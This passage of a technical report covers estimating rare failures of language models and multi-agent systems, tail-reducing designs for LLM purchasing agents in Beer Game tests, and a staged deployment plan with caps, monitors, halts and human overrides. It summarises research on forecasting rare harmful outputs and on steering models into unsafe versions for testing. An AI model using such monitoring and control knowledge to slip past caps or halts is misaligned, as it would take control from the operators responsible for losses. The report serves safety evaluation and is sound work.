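Researchers have begun to use the method on single language models. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimated how often random inputs would lead small models to produce a particular word or word fragment. The probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. They fitted a distribution to the models' activations, the numbers a model computes before it produces an output, and then applied splitting to the activations, so the estimates will be wrong if the distribution is wrong.

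Their method was generally less biased than the best earlier one. But the earlier method could do better when the scoring penalised underestimates heavily, because it tended to overestimate. An assessor deciding whether a system is safe may prefer an overestimate to an underestimate.

Two other projects replace the hand-made score. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses signals inside the model to decide which unfinished answers get more samples. *SCARCE* (2026) learns a score from data and estimates how often a model breaks its safety policy when a given share of its users is hostile.

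### Making failures more common

Importance sampling replaces the system with a version that fails more often, then corrects for the change. Let p(y) be the probability that the real system produces run y, and q(y) the probability under the altered version. Φ(y) is 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise. With N runs of the altered version,

estimated failure rate = (1/N) Σ [p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ)] Φ(yᵢ)

If the altered version makes every kind of failure 1,000 times as likely, each observed failure counts as a thousandth of a failure. A true rate of one in 10,000 becomes one in ten, so 1,000 runs produce about 100 failures and estimate the true rate with a relative error of about 9%. Plain sampling would need about 1.1 million runs for the same error.

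The method is unreliable when the altered version makes some failures more common and others rarer. Suppose a system can fail in two ways, each with a probability of one in 20,000 per run. The altered version makes the first 2,000 times as common but the second only a tenth as common. In 199 of 200 tests of 1,000 runs each, the second kind never appears, and the estimate is typically half the true rate. In the remaining test it appears once, with a weight of 10, and the estimate is about 100 times too high. The average over many tests is correct, but a tester usually runs only one.

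The usual check on the weights wouldn't help either. Yang and colleagues warn that observed weights can't confirm that the altered version covers failures nobody has seen. All failures in the 199 tests have equal weights, so the estimate would look stable even if the altered version didn't cover other failures.

Long runs and multiple agents make the problem worse, because the weight of a run is the product of the ratios for all its decisions. Suppose the ratios are independent and lognormal, and each typically varies by 20%. For one agent making 25 decisions, 1,000 observed failures give as much information as about 370 equally weighted ones. For four agents making 100 decisions in total, they give as much as about 18. A tester can limit this loss of information by altering only a few decisions. For example, an error that one agent makes once in 1,000 runs could be planted in half of the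 test runs, and each run containing it would get a weight of 1/500.

Angell and colleagues created unsafe versions of language models by adding a fixed vector to their activations. Their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. Yang and colleagues went further by retraining part of the model to produce the rare event. They tested 319 events for which they could obtain reference probabilities, such as a particular word or word fragment appearing in a short text.

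For events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, in texts of 50 word fragments, the method needed about 1,100 samples to estimate the probability within a factor of ten 95% of the time. Plain sampling would have needed 92 million samples for the same accuracy. With retraining included, the method was still more than 800 times as efficient.

The advantage was much smaller for events in which three given words had to appear in any order. After accounting for training, the gain was at most 11-fold, and the method was less efficient than plain sampling for the more common of these events. The three-word events were less rare, which explains part of the difference, but they could also occur in more ways. A failure that requires mistakes by several agents is more like these events than like the appearance of a single word.

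Importance sampling requires the probability of each output under both versions. Both teams' methods also need access to the model's internals, which a firm that rents its model often lacks.

### Extrapolating from the worst runs

Extreme value theory uses the largest losses in a test to estimate the chance of still larger ones. The tester chooses a high threshold u and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the losses above it. If k of n runs exceed the threshold, the chance of a loss X above some larger value x is

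P(X > x) = (k/n) × (1 + ξ(x − u)/β)^(−1/ξ)

The scale β sets how widely the excess losses spread, and the shape ξ sets how slowly the tail thins. When ξ is 0, the part after k/n becomes e^(−(x − u)/β). Losses have a maximum if ξ is negative, and the average loss is infinite if ξ is 1 or more.

Take a test with 1,000 runs, 50 of which cost more than 5,000. With β = 1,000, the formula gives:

| Shape ξ | Chance of a cost above 20,000 | 1% AV@R |
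|---|---|---|
| 0 | one in 65 million | 7,600 |
| 0.2 | one in 20,000 | 8,600 |
| 0.5 | one in 1,400 | 11,900 |

An estimate of ξ = 0.2 from 50 runs has a standard error of about 0.17, so the data would be compatible with every row. Across the rows, the AV@R varies by a factor of 1.6, but the chance of a cost above 20,000 varies by a factor of about 45,000, so extrapolation is much more useful just beyond the observed losses than far beyond them. Raising the threshold leaves fewer runs to fit, while lowering it includes ordinary runs that may follow a different pattern.

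The formula also assumes that losses larger than those observed come from the same process. Recovery times after short server interruptions might fit a smooth curve, but that curve would not predict the failure in the retry-storm example, where the server recovered from a one-minute stop but never recovered from a five-minute stop.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied a related method to single models. For each request, they calculated the probability p of a harmful output and converted it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). They then assumed that, among the highest scores, the share of requests above a given score follows

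ln(share) = aψ + b

On the converted scale, this is an exponential tail (ξ = 0). The line was fitted to the ten highest scores from a test of 100 to 1,000 requests, then extended to predict the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000.

In tests using requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. Jones and colleagues note that the result can depend heavily on which ten requests happen to score highest. They also assume that users will send the same kinds of requests as the testers did.

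To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. Angell and colleagues later used importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful answer, as judged by another model. They accurately predicted the worst risks among 70% of their 7,725 rephrased requests from the other 30%. This was an easier test of extrapolation, because the larger group was only about twice the size of the smaller one, and a random split probably placed versions of the same request in both.

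### Several agents at once

A limited search found no study that uses splitting, importance sampling or extreme value theory to estimate how often a group of interacting language-model agents fails, although one may exist. Even for single models, *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "still in its infancy". Angell and colleagues give a formula for multi-turn conversations between a model and a simulated user, but they haven't tested it.

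Most research on risk in groups of agents addresses problems other than estimating rare failures. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses records of past runs to estimate which agents are likely to be wrong, given the messages they received. *Before Agents Speak* (2026) estimates each agent's risk before the agents exchange messages, then combines the risks along the links between them. Both can help a tester decide which agent to examine, but neither estimates the probability of a rare failure of the whole system. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) compares safeguards by the highest risk scores that workflow steps receive under each, so it measures the tail only within the test.

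Splitting looks like the most practical of the three methods for the purchasing agents. It doesn't need the models' output probabilities, and copying four prompts and a table of stocks is easy. It would be much harder to use with agents at other companies, because a tester can't save their state and restart them.

### Searching for the worst case

All these estimates depend on the conditions in the test. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Assured Autonomy*, propose testing operational agents against the most damaging change in those conditions. In their minimax formulation, the designer chooses a policy θ to minimise the worst expected cost:

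min_θ max_(P ∈ 𝒫(P₀)) E_P[C(θ, x)]

Here x is a scenario, such as a pattern of demand and delivery delays, and C is the policy's cost in that scenario. P₀ is the estimated distribution of scenarios. The ambiguity set 𝒫(P₀) contains the other distributions that the designer considers plausible. If the inner maximum is V, the policy's expected cost is at most V under every distribution in the set. The designer doesn't need to know how likely the worst distribution is, but the bound may not hold for distributions outside the set.

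One simple set allows every outcome to be up to k times as likely as estimated. Applied to the two systems from the start of this report, it gives these worst-case average costs:

| k | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 100 | 140 |
| 20 | 100 | 290 |
| 100 | 100 | 1,090 |

The worst-case average over this set equals the AV@R at α = 1/k, so with k = 20 the result for System B is the same as its 5% AV@R. Choosing the size of the set therefore means choosing how far into the tail to look. This choice can change which system does better. If System A had a cost of 150 in every run, B would do better than A in the stress test with k = 5 but worse with k = 20.

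This kind of set can't include an outcome whose estimated probability is zero, since zero times 20 is still zero. Sets based on Wasserstein distance can include a level of demand that nobody has seen before, because they limit how much probability may move and how far. But the limit has to be large enough. In the retry-storm example, a set that contained only one-minute interruptions would make the server look safer than it is.

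Dai and colleagues recommend setting the size of the set from past periods of stress and reporting normal and worst-case results together. They also recommend linking the bounds to monitoring, so that a breach during operation triggers a response. A new multi-agent system has no past periods of stress to calibrate against, so its designer would have to justify the set another way, such as from known delays and supplier failures.

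Finding the inner maximum is also difficult. In the delayed network model, Pandey and Motee could bound the worst case with formulas. With four language-model agents, a tester can learn how harmful a scenario is only by running it, and the result varies between runs. Dai and colleagues suggest using a generative model to search for scenarios that would damage the particular policy in use. Such a search may find serious failures that a random test would miss. If it finds none, it may still have overlooked a worse scenario, so the guarantee no longer holds. Their article is conceptual, so it doesn't show how well such a search would work on language-model agents.

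### The limits of testing

Butler and Finelli (1993) argue in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods can't establish the very low failure rates that life-critical software requires. For flight-critical aircraft systems, a common target was at most one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this would take three billion flights without a failure, or about 3.4 million years of testing. Even demonstrating the bound of one in 10,000 for the Beer Game would take more than 14,000 years if the games ran in real time. Testers therefore have to rely on simulators, and no number of simulated runs can show that a simulator has left nothing out.

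Redundancy doesn't solve the problem, because even a small share of common causes can account for nearly all joint failures, as it did with the three voting agents. In a companion paper, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently at such low rates. For language models, the measured correlations between errors are already strong evidence against independence.

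Splitting and importance sampling reduce the number of runs needed to estimate rare failures, which weakens the part of the argument that rests on that number. Yang and colleagues estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion and checked them against reference values. However, they had full access to a small model, a fixed prompt and an exact definition of the event. A firm with several agents in a changing market has none of these advantages. To avoid an impossible number of runs, it would have to rely on assumptions about its simulator, its scenarios and the routes to failure.

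The objection is weaker when the required reliability is modest. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that can be justified scientifically "relatively modest", but such levels may be enough for many purchasing systems. Ordinary testing can verify a failure rate of one in 1,000 runs, and that rate is acceptable if each failure is cheap.

Evidence about a system's structure can supply that second condition. Suppose a program outside the agents blocks any order that could lead to a loss above 500, and engineers can verify the program by inspecting its code. After 3,000 independent clean runs, the failure rate is at most 0.1% with 95% confidence, so unseen failures add at most 0.5 to the average loss per run. They add at most 50 to the 1% AV@R, because they make up no more than a tenth of the worst 1% of runs. Testing alone could not establish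 either limit on losses, because it does not limit the size of a failure.

Structural evidence can also make a clean test more informative. Suppose a review of the design justifies 90% confidence that a certain failure is impossible, and its rate is unknown if it is possible. By Bayes' rule, the expected failure rate after n clean runs is at most about 0.04/n, whatever the unknown rate is. With 3,000 runs, that is about one in 76,000. If the review justified only 50% confidence, the limit would be about 0.28/n, or one in 11,000 for the same number of runs. These limits apply to an average over both possibilities, so they aren't directly comparable with the 3/n bound, and they are reliable only if the confidence in the review is justified.

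Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that engineers can analyse a system's reliability accurately only if few components interact and their failures affect one another in simple ways. Four purchasing agents that exchange only order quantities might meet this requirement. Twenty agents in a group chat would not, because each can influence all the others. Their operator would have to restrict those links before claiming to have analysed the system's reliability accurately.

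## Design changes that reduce the tail

An operator who can't measure how often a rare failure happens can still make it less likely or less harmful. Some design changes have been tried on groups of language-model agents, while the arguments for others come from control theory or experience in other industries.

| Change | What it acts on | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Caps on spending or orders | Size of each action | Beer Game tests |
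| Joint training | How agents react | Beer Game tests |
| Shared data | What agents see | Beer Game tests, with mixed results |
| Checks between agents | Errors in messages | Tests with planted errors |
| Different base models | Common causes | Tests of forecasts and votes, not of supply chains |
| Weaker reactions, shorter delays, fewer links, buffers | Growth of disturbances | Control theory and supply-chain models |
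| Automatic halts | Speed of spread | Stock exchanges and cloud services |

### Caps on spending

Long and colleagues gave each agent in the Beer Game a fixed budget that its orders could not exceed. The budget lowered the mean cost of a game by 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, 39% for GPT-4o mini and 25% for GPT-5 mini. The coefficient of variation of Llama's costs fell from 46% to 37%, and because the mean also fell, the standard deviation dropped by more than half.

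In the 25-week games of the 2026 study, the budget was twice the total customer demand. For the untrained Qwen-3 4B, the budget cut the mean cost by 22% and the highest cost in 30 runs by 45%. The second row below is calculated from those percentages, and the third shows training results discussed later.

| Qwen-3 4B | Mean cost | Coefficient of variation | Highest cost in 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
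| Untrained | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| Untrained, with budget | about 1,240 | 12% | about 1,570 |
| Trained together | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

With the budget, the worst run cost about 1.3 times the mean, compared with 1.8 times without it. A cap should have this effect because it mostly changes the runs in which agents panic. Thirty runs are too few to rule out rarer, worse ones.

A cap that is too loose takes effect only after the damage is done. In the worked example with one oversized order, shoppers would buy 100 cases in 25 weeks, so the budget would cover 200 cases. By week 5, the factory's agent would have used 180 of them, and the budget would not yet have blocked any order.

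An order cap that is too tight prevents recovery. If shoppers buy 8 cases a week and an agent may order only 7, the shortage grows by one case a week. Even a cap equal to demand is too low after a shock, because the firm must also refill its stock, as Sterman's simulated manufacturer did.

The experiment avoided much of this difficulty by basing the budget on the game's actual demand, which a real firm learns only afterwards. Suppose a firm expects sales of 4 cases a week and budgets for 200 cases, but sales rise to 12 in week 5. Its agent runs out of money by week 20 even if it only replaces what it sells.

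Long and colleagues also suggest capping the size of each order, or blocking new orders once stock passes a threshold. A threshold that counts only beer in the warehouse repeats the agents' mistake of ignoring beer already on order. In the worked example, the factory's agent brewed 100 cases in week 5 when its warehouse was empty, so that threshold would not have blocked the order. A limit on stock plus beer on order could have blocked it, because 72 cases were already in the tanks.

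An upper limit on orders does not protect against ordering too little. With the worked example's starting stocks and the study's demand, a retailer's agent that never ordered would incur $1,680 in backlog costs, more than the untrained chain's average total cost.

### Training the agents together

The 2026 study also retrained Qwen-3 4B with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. GRPO plays a group of games with the current model and compares the results. Each decision gets a score, called its advantage:

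advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The reward is the negative of the cost, so lower costs earn higher rewards. If the retailer's agent orders 8, 10, 20 and 30 cases in week 6 of four separate games, and the resulting costs are 40, 60, 90 and 130, the advantages are about +1.2, +0.6, −0.3 and −1.5. Training makes the two smaller orders more likely and the two larger ones less likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

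When feedback is late, it matters which costs the reward counts. A reward based only on the next week's cost would have encouraged the oversized order in the worked example. The best version in the study scored each decision on all costs from that week to the end of the game. That total includes costs caused by other decisions, but comparing several games averages out some of this noise.

All four agents trained one shared model, so the factory agent's experience also changed the retailer agent's decisions. After training, each firm ran its own copy and saw only its own data. The agents trained on simulated random demand and were tested on the usual jump in demand from 4 to 8 cases.

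Training cut the mean cost from 1,585 to 952, and the worst trained run cost 1,353, less than the untrained average. No agent ordered 100 cases or more in any week, although orders were not capped. Adding a cap brought only a small further gain. The tests used only one demand pattern, so it is unclear how the trained agents would handle, for example, a supplier that stops delivering.

The researchers also trained a separate model for each firm to reduce that firm's costs, and these agents did worse than untrained ones. The researchers say this is because local training doesn't teach coordination. An agent that over-orders protects itself from a backlog while its supplier bears much of the cost. Each agent also has to learn while the other three keep changing, so a rule that worked in one round of training may fail in the next.

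The shared model, which learned from all four positions, is a likelier cause of the difference than the reward. In the best version of joint training, each agent's reward was also based on its own costs, not on those of the whole chain. Testing both shared and separate models with rewards based on own costs and on total costs would settle this.

The answer affects what independent firms would need to share. If joint training requires real cost data from every firm, competitors will rarely agree to it. But if a shared model is enough, a software supplier could train one on simulated chains and offer it to every firm. The firms would still have to adopt it together, and nobody has tested a chain in which only one firm uses the trained agent. Any flaw left by training would also be present at every firm, so the shared model would be a common cause of failure.

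A firm that rents a closed model usually can't retrain it this way, but it can still impose a budget.

### Sharing information

In the Beer Game, the wholesaler's agent can't tell whether a large order reflects higher sales or a retailer ordering extra as a precaution. Long and colleagues report that when a central program sent every agent that week's consumer demand, the mean cost fell for every model tested, by 7% for the small Qwen model, 18% for GPT-5 mini, 25% for Llama 4 Maverick and 38% for GPT-4o mini.

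Giving the models more data sometimes made results worse. A five-week sales history with an analysis of its volatility cut GPT-4o mini's cost by 69%, but stronger models did worse with it than with current sales alone. Data on stock positions and beer on order helped little and often increased the swings. These comparisons use average costs, so the effect on the worst runs is unknown.

The benefits also overlap. For GPT-5 mini, adding current sales data to the budget lowered the mean cost only from 1,608 to 1,596.

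Sharing stock data worked better in Jiang and colleagues' experiments. When every agent could see the stocks and backlogs of all four firms, order variance fell in all four set-ups. With GPT-5, the median fell from 13.9 to 11.9 and the mean from 31.4 to 13.7, so most of the improvement came from fewer extreme cases. Their agents knew the range of customer demand in advance, whereas demand in the other study jumped without warning. This difference may explain why the results disagree, but no experiment has isolated its effect. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) cites an experiment with people by Croson and Donohue, in which sharing stock data reduced the bullwhip effect but did not eliminate it.

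Full sharing may not be necessary. In *LLM-based Agents in Supply Chain Games*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that sharing between two neighbouring firms brought benefits comparable to sharing among all four. Replacing two of four Llama agents with stronger models while those two firms shared data reduced order variance to about the level of an all-Qwen chain.

Without shared data, improving one firm's agent can raise costs for the supply chain as a whole. When Jiang and colleagues upgraded only the wholesaler's, distributor's or factory's agent, that firm's costs fell but the total cost rose, so a firm looking only at its own accounts would have judged the upgrade a success.

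A shared feed of sales data creates its own risk because one wrong figure reaches every agent at once. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, an error in a shared input did far more harm than the same error given to one agent.

Changing the prompt takes less work than building a data feed, but the effect is hard to predict. Asking agents to minimise "the weighted average of backlog and holding costs" instead of total costs cut costs by 44% with GPT-4o mini. The 2026 study describes the effect on stronger models as negligible, but its results show costs rising by 22% for GPT-5 mini and 70% for the small Qwen model.

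### Weaker reactions and shorter delays

An agent that refills only part of a shortage each week passes on a smaller disturbance, an effect called damping. The table shows the calculated effect of damping on the overreacting rule when the retailer orders 8 cases too many, deliveries take three weeks and agents ignore beer on order. The last column describes a shortage at a single firm whose supplier always delivers.

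| Share of the shortage refilled each week | Factory's first large order, above normal | Eventual change in the disturbance per week |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 64 cases | +15% |
| 50% | 27 cases | −6% |
| 25% | 16 cases | −23% |
| 15% | 12 cases | −33% |
| 5% | 9 cases | −6% |

Damping works best in the middle of this range. An agent that refills 5% of its shortage each week recovers as slowly as one that refills half, and a second shock may arrive before the first has passed. An agent that counted its outstanding orders could refill the whole shortage at once without starting a swing.

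A program outside the agent could damp its orders by scaling down any request above recent sales. The agent might then ask for more than it needs, as human buyers do when suppliers ration goods. The program should therefore calculate the shortage itself instead of scaling the agent's request.

Shorter delivery times also help. In the order-up-to model, cutting the lead time from four weeks to two nearly halved the minimum variance at the factory. This usually requires faster freight or a nearer supplier.

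Speeding up decisions without speeding up deliveries makes the system less stable. If an agent decides weekly and deliveries take three weeks, it can order up to 62% of a shortage each time without causing swings in stock that keep growing. If it decides daily, the limit is about 8%, because it makes 21 decisions before the first delivery arrives. A firm that replaces a weekly planning meeting with an agent that orders every day therefore has to make the agent order a smaller share of the shortage each time.

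Removing links also weakens a network's total reaction, but in the delay model this helped dense networks only near their stability limit. Dividing a fixed total strength among the links worked better there, though nobody has tested such a rule on language-model agents.

### Buffers

Extra stock lets a firm keep filling orders while it waits for late deliveries. The firm takes on a small regular cost to avoid an occasional large loss. Holding 20 extra cases at each of the four firms for 25 weeks would cost $1,000, which is more than the trained agents' average total cost of $952.

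A larger buffer doesn't shrink an agent's orders if the agent tries to keep the buffer full. If every firm in the worked example aimed for a stock of 32 cases instead of 12, the first large orders would still be 20, 36 and 68 cases. The firms would no longer run out during this first wave, but each agent would still treat the fall in its stock as a shortage.

To absorb the disturbance, the agents have to let the stock fall. If they refilled it only when it dropped below 12, the wholesaler, distributor and factory would each pass on an order for 12. Their stocks would recover when the retailer cut its orders to use up the surplus.

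### Checks between agents

The filter that Xie and colleagues placed between agents stopped most planted errors, but every check takes time. *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG* (2026), which covers agents that look up documents, reports that a confidence check between stages takes an average of 38 milliseconds. Stopping to retrieve the source again adds 320 milliseconds.

Such delays don't matter when deliveries take weeks, but they can matter between fast agents. If the unit of time in the delay model were one second, the complete graph of ten agents with a delay of 0.15 seconds would be just under its stability limit of 0.157 seconds. Adding a 38-millisecond check to every reading would make the complete graph unstable, while the ring would remain stable.

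Human review adds delay. In the order-up-to model, adding a week for approval to every order in the Beer Game would raise the minimum variance at the factory by about 38%. Reviewers would have to remove at least 28% of the variance in the agents' own decisions to offset this increase. Reviewing only unusually large orders would avoid most of the delay, but those orders would then arrive late, perhaps during a real shortage.

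*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that validation at each handover catches malformed or out-of-range content, but not content that is well formed but wrong. A range check would stop an order for 800 cases, but it would probably pass the wholesaler's order for 20 in the worked example, which looked ordinary and still led to a production run of 100 at the factory.

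### Different base models

Mixing models reduces the chance that all agents fail on the same input, though the measured benefit is modest. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the errors of two agents had a correlation of 0.68 when they used the same model and 0.40 when they used different models. By the variance formula for averages, averaging ten agents that share a model reduces error variance about as much as averaging 1.4 independent agents. If each of the ten uses a different model, the equivalent is about 2.2.

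Buying models from several companies doesn't guarantee that they will fail in different ways. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that counting providers or model families can overstate how different the models are. An operator should run the candidate models on the same inputs and compare their failures. Reid and colleagues note that a mixed fleet also requires more resources, is harder to maintain, and is less predictable than a fleet that uses one standard model.

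Model diversity probably helps a supply chain less than it helps a vote. The four purchasing agents do different jobs, so nobody averages their answers, and one agent's error still passes to the next. Diversity also conflicts with joint training, which worked best when every firm had the same model.

Conventional software differs more from a language model than another language model does. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), a proposal for managing investments, recommends combining several language models with deterministic optimisers, which always give the same output for the same input. In the Beer Game experiments by Jiang and colleagues, a simple ordering rule produced no statistically significant amplification. A firm could let a language model read suppliers' messages and use such a rule to set the order quantity. The rule would add no random variation, although the model could still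 misread a message and give the rule a wrong number.

### Automatic halts

A halt can stop a cascade that moves too fast for people to respond. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes doing this in stages for markets of AI agents. Monitors would watch for warning signs such as a rapid rise in transactions. They would first raise transaction costs or limit the request rate of particular agents, and in extreme cases would pause all non-essential activity until someone had classified the problem. The proposal has not been tested, and evidence from other systems is mixed. In the flash crash of 2010, a five-second pause came just before futures prices stopped falling. In the AWS outage, however, an automatic safeguard removed working capacity until engineers switched it off.

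Restarting the agents can be harder than stopping them. In the retry-storm example, 720 outdated requests are waiting when the server comes back. If the agents stop sending, the server clears these in 7.2 minutes, but by then about 576 new tasks have joined the 400 still unanswered. If the agents then send all 976 at once, the server can answer only the first 200 before the rest time out, and the storm starts again. If they send at most 100 requests a minute in total, the backlog clears in about 49 minutes.

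Halting one agent can also disrupt the agents that depend on it. Suppose a monitor stops the distributor's agent from placing orders for three weeks. With normal stocks and sales of 4 cases a week, the distributor could still fill every order, though its warehouse would be empty by the end. But a monitor is most likely to act during a surge, when the warehouse may already be empty. The distributor then couldn't supply the wholesaler, whose agent might respond by ordering even more.

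A safer design replaces the halted agent with a simple fallback, such as ordering exactly what customers order, so that goods keep moving while people investigate.

Some halts also leave a job half finished. Xie and colleagues cite a case in which an airline cancels a flight and related bookings conflict because the agents cannot roll back earlier steps. Saved checkpoints and prepared reversals, such as cancelling the hotel, reduce this risk. They work only for actions that can still be reversed, so any check on a non-refundable room must happen before the agent books it.

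## Deciding whether to deploy

A firm that has mapped its agents' links, estimated their failure rates and limited their orders still has to decide how much the agents may do on their own. It can start by granting a little authority, then grant more if the results meet a standard it set beforehand.

### Measuring authority

Dai and colleagues argue that an agent needs more explicit limits as its autonomy grows, and they describe autonomy along six dimensions. For a purchasing agent, each dimension can be put as a practical question.

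| Dimension | Question | Answer in a cautious trial |
|---|---|---|
| Action scope | What can the agent do? | Order one beer from one supplier |
| Commitment authority | What can it commit the firm to without approval? | Orders within a fixed cap |
| Action latency | How soon does a decision take effect? | After a day, so a planner can cancel it |
| Override structure | Who can stop the agent, and how? | The planner on duty, with a switch outside the agent |
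| Coupling over time | How long do today's orders affect later ones? | Three weeks, or up to twelve in a shortage |
| Guardrail tightness | How close are the fixed limits to normal behaviour? | A limit of 40 cases when 36 is normal |

The firm can choose five of these settings freely, but the coupling over time depends mostly on how long deliveries take.

Before authority expands, Dai and colleagues want evidence of five properties of the running system. Each property needs a signal that someone can measure, an action chosen in advance, and a person responsible for taking it. For the purchasing agents, the signals and actions might be:

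| Property | What the firm has to show | Warning signal | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Orders fit the available cash, storage and brewing capacity | The cap blocks an agent's orders three weeks in a row | A planner checks the agent's data |
| Robustness to shift | Costs stay acceptable when demand or delivery times change | Deliveries take longer than in any test | A simple ordering rule takes over |
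| Detectability | Trouble becomes visible in time to act | Factory orders swing far more than sales | A planner reviews every order |
| Recoverability | The chain returns to normal after a fault | Backlogs still grow four weeks after a fault | People take over ordering |
| Auditability | Someone can reconstruct who ordered what, and why | An order lacks a complete record | The software blocks the order |

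The model may not follow an instruction in the agent's prompt to keep its orders within a feasible limit, so software outside the agent has to enforce that limit.

### One assessment from start to finish

Suppose a brewing group owns all four firms in the chain and sells ten beers. Each beer has its own four agents, and all forty run on the same model. The thresholds below are illustrative.

| Stage | Evidence required | Stop rule | Who decides |
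|---|---|---|---|
| Tail criterion | A signed limit on losses | No tests start without it | Finance director |
| Simulation | 3,000 independent seasons within the limit, and recovery from every planted fault | One season above the limit ends the attempt, and the group allows only two attempts | Head of risk |
| Alongside people | 26 weeks of proposed orders, with each agent's gain measured | The gains multiply to more than 3 along the chain | Head of planning |
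| Limited authority | 25 weeks with one beer, then 25 weeks with five, and successful stop drills | Repeated alarms, or costs outside the simulated range | The planner on duty stops the agents, and the head of risk restarts them |
| Wider release | Evidence that the ten beers are very unlikely to fail together | The same alarms, plus a limit on total cost | Finance director |

The plan should name a person and a deputy for each role. Reid and colleagues describe why conventional risk assessments struggle with general-purpose agents. Assessors must approve a list of activities, but nobody can list everything such an agent might do. One option they raise is to treat the agent like an apprentice, who earns trust over time. But unlike an apprentice, software can't be held responsible for its mistakes, so a person must be responsible for them.

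The group can absorb ordering costs of $30,000 in a 25-week season across the beers that agents control. It therefore requires 95% confidence that costs exceed $30,000 in fewer than one season in 1,000. It also limits the 5% AV@R to $20,000, which would exclude a system whose bad seasons are survivable but frequent. To protect customers as well, the group could add a limit on backlogs, which Dai and colleagues write in roughly this form:

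max_(P ∈ 𝒫(P₀)) AV@R_α(Bₜ) ≤ τ

Here Bₜ is the backlog in week t, and τ is the highest AV@R that the group accepts under any distribution in the ambiguity set.

The group has to fix these numbers before it sees any results, or it could choose limits that its agents happen to meet. It also has to state in advance which test runs it may discard, because leaving out a single extreme run can greatly change the average, as it did for the human teams in the Beer Game.

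Each simulated season should include all ten beers, because a flaw in the shared model could affect them together. Reid and colleagues recommend introducing faults such as unavailable agents, late responses and contradictory data, then measuring whether the system contains or amplifies them. Dai and colleagues describe how electricity planners go further by simulating one failure, allowing the permitted corrections, and then adding another. The brewery could simulate the distributor stopping deliveries, then sales doubling before stocks recover.

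The stop rule for the simulation is strict. A system that fails once in 10,000 seasons, a tenth of the permitted rate, would still have a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 runs. But repeating the test until the system passes would be worse. A system that fails once in 1,000 seasons has a 5% chance of passing one attempt. If the changes between attempts don't reduce its failure rate, it has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten.

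In the next stage, the agents read live data and propose orders, while people place the real ones. This reveals faulty data and strange proposals without risking money, but it breaks the feedback loop. Suppose the retailer's manager orders 12 cases instead of the usual 4, and the other managers each order 12 in turn. The overreacting agents from the worked example would propose the orders in the middle column.

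| Agent | Proposal while people order | Order if agents acted |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesaler | 20 cases | 20 cases |
| Distributor | 20 cases | 36 cases |
| Factory | 20 cases | 68 cases |

The proposals look moderate because each agent reacts to a sensible human order instead of another agent's exaggerated one. To predict how the agents would behave in live use, the assessor has to multiply their gains. Each agent turns 8 extra cases into 16, so its gain is 2, and three such agents have a combined gain of 8. That exceeds the limit of 3, so these agents would fail the stage.

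Limited authority restores the feedback loop, so the group needs a limit on losses that doesn't depend on the agents behaving well. A program outside the agents keeps each firm's stock plus beer on order to at most 40 cases per beer. With the demand used in the Beer Game experiments, the cost of one beer over a season then has an upper limit:

- If no new orders reach the retailer, its backlog costs $1,680.
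- The retailer's stock costs at most $20 a week, or $500 over the season.
- Each of the other three firms either stores up to 40 cases or owes its customer up to 40. That costs at most $40 a week, or $3,000 for all three over the season.

The total is $5,180 for one beer and $25,900 for five, which is below the group's limit of $30,000. The group can therefore give agents control of five beers even if its simulator is wrong, as long as the cap works and demand doesn't exceed the assumed level. Leaving people in charge of the other five also keeps the planners in practice, as Reid and colleagues advise.

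The maximum cost for all ten beers is $51,800, so the cap no longer guarantees that the total stays within the $30,000 limit. Six beers at their maximum cost would exceed it. If each beer had a 1% chance of reaching its maximum in a season and these failures were independent, six or more would fail together about twice in ten billion seasons. If a tenth of the failures had a shared cause that affected all ten beers, it would happen about once in 1,000 seasons, and the group would just miss its own criterion. The decision on wider release depends mainly on whether failures could share a cause. If the group can't rule that out, it can lower the cap, use different models or stay at five beers.

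### When an override comes too late

A person who can stop the agents prevents a loss only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the loss can't be undone

In the worked example with one oversized order, the loss becomes hard to undo when the factory starts brewing. Suppose stopping the agents replaces each of the four with a rule that orders exactly what its customer just ordered.

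| Stop takes effect | Factory's largest production run |
|---|---|
| Week 3 | 20 cases |
| Week 4 | 36 cases |
| Week 5 | 68 cases |
| Never | At least 100 cases |

An alarm for any order above four times sales would sound in week 2, when the wholesaler's agent orders 20 cases. A planner who stopped the agents within a week would limit the factory to 20 cases, but one who took three weeks would be too late to prevent it from brewing 68. An alarm for rising costs would sound only in week 4, because costs fall at first, and by then the factory would already be brewing the 68 cases.

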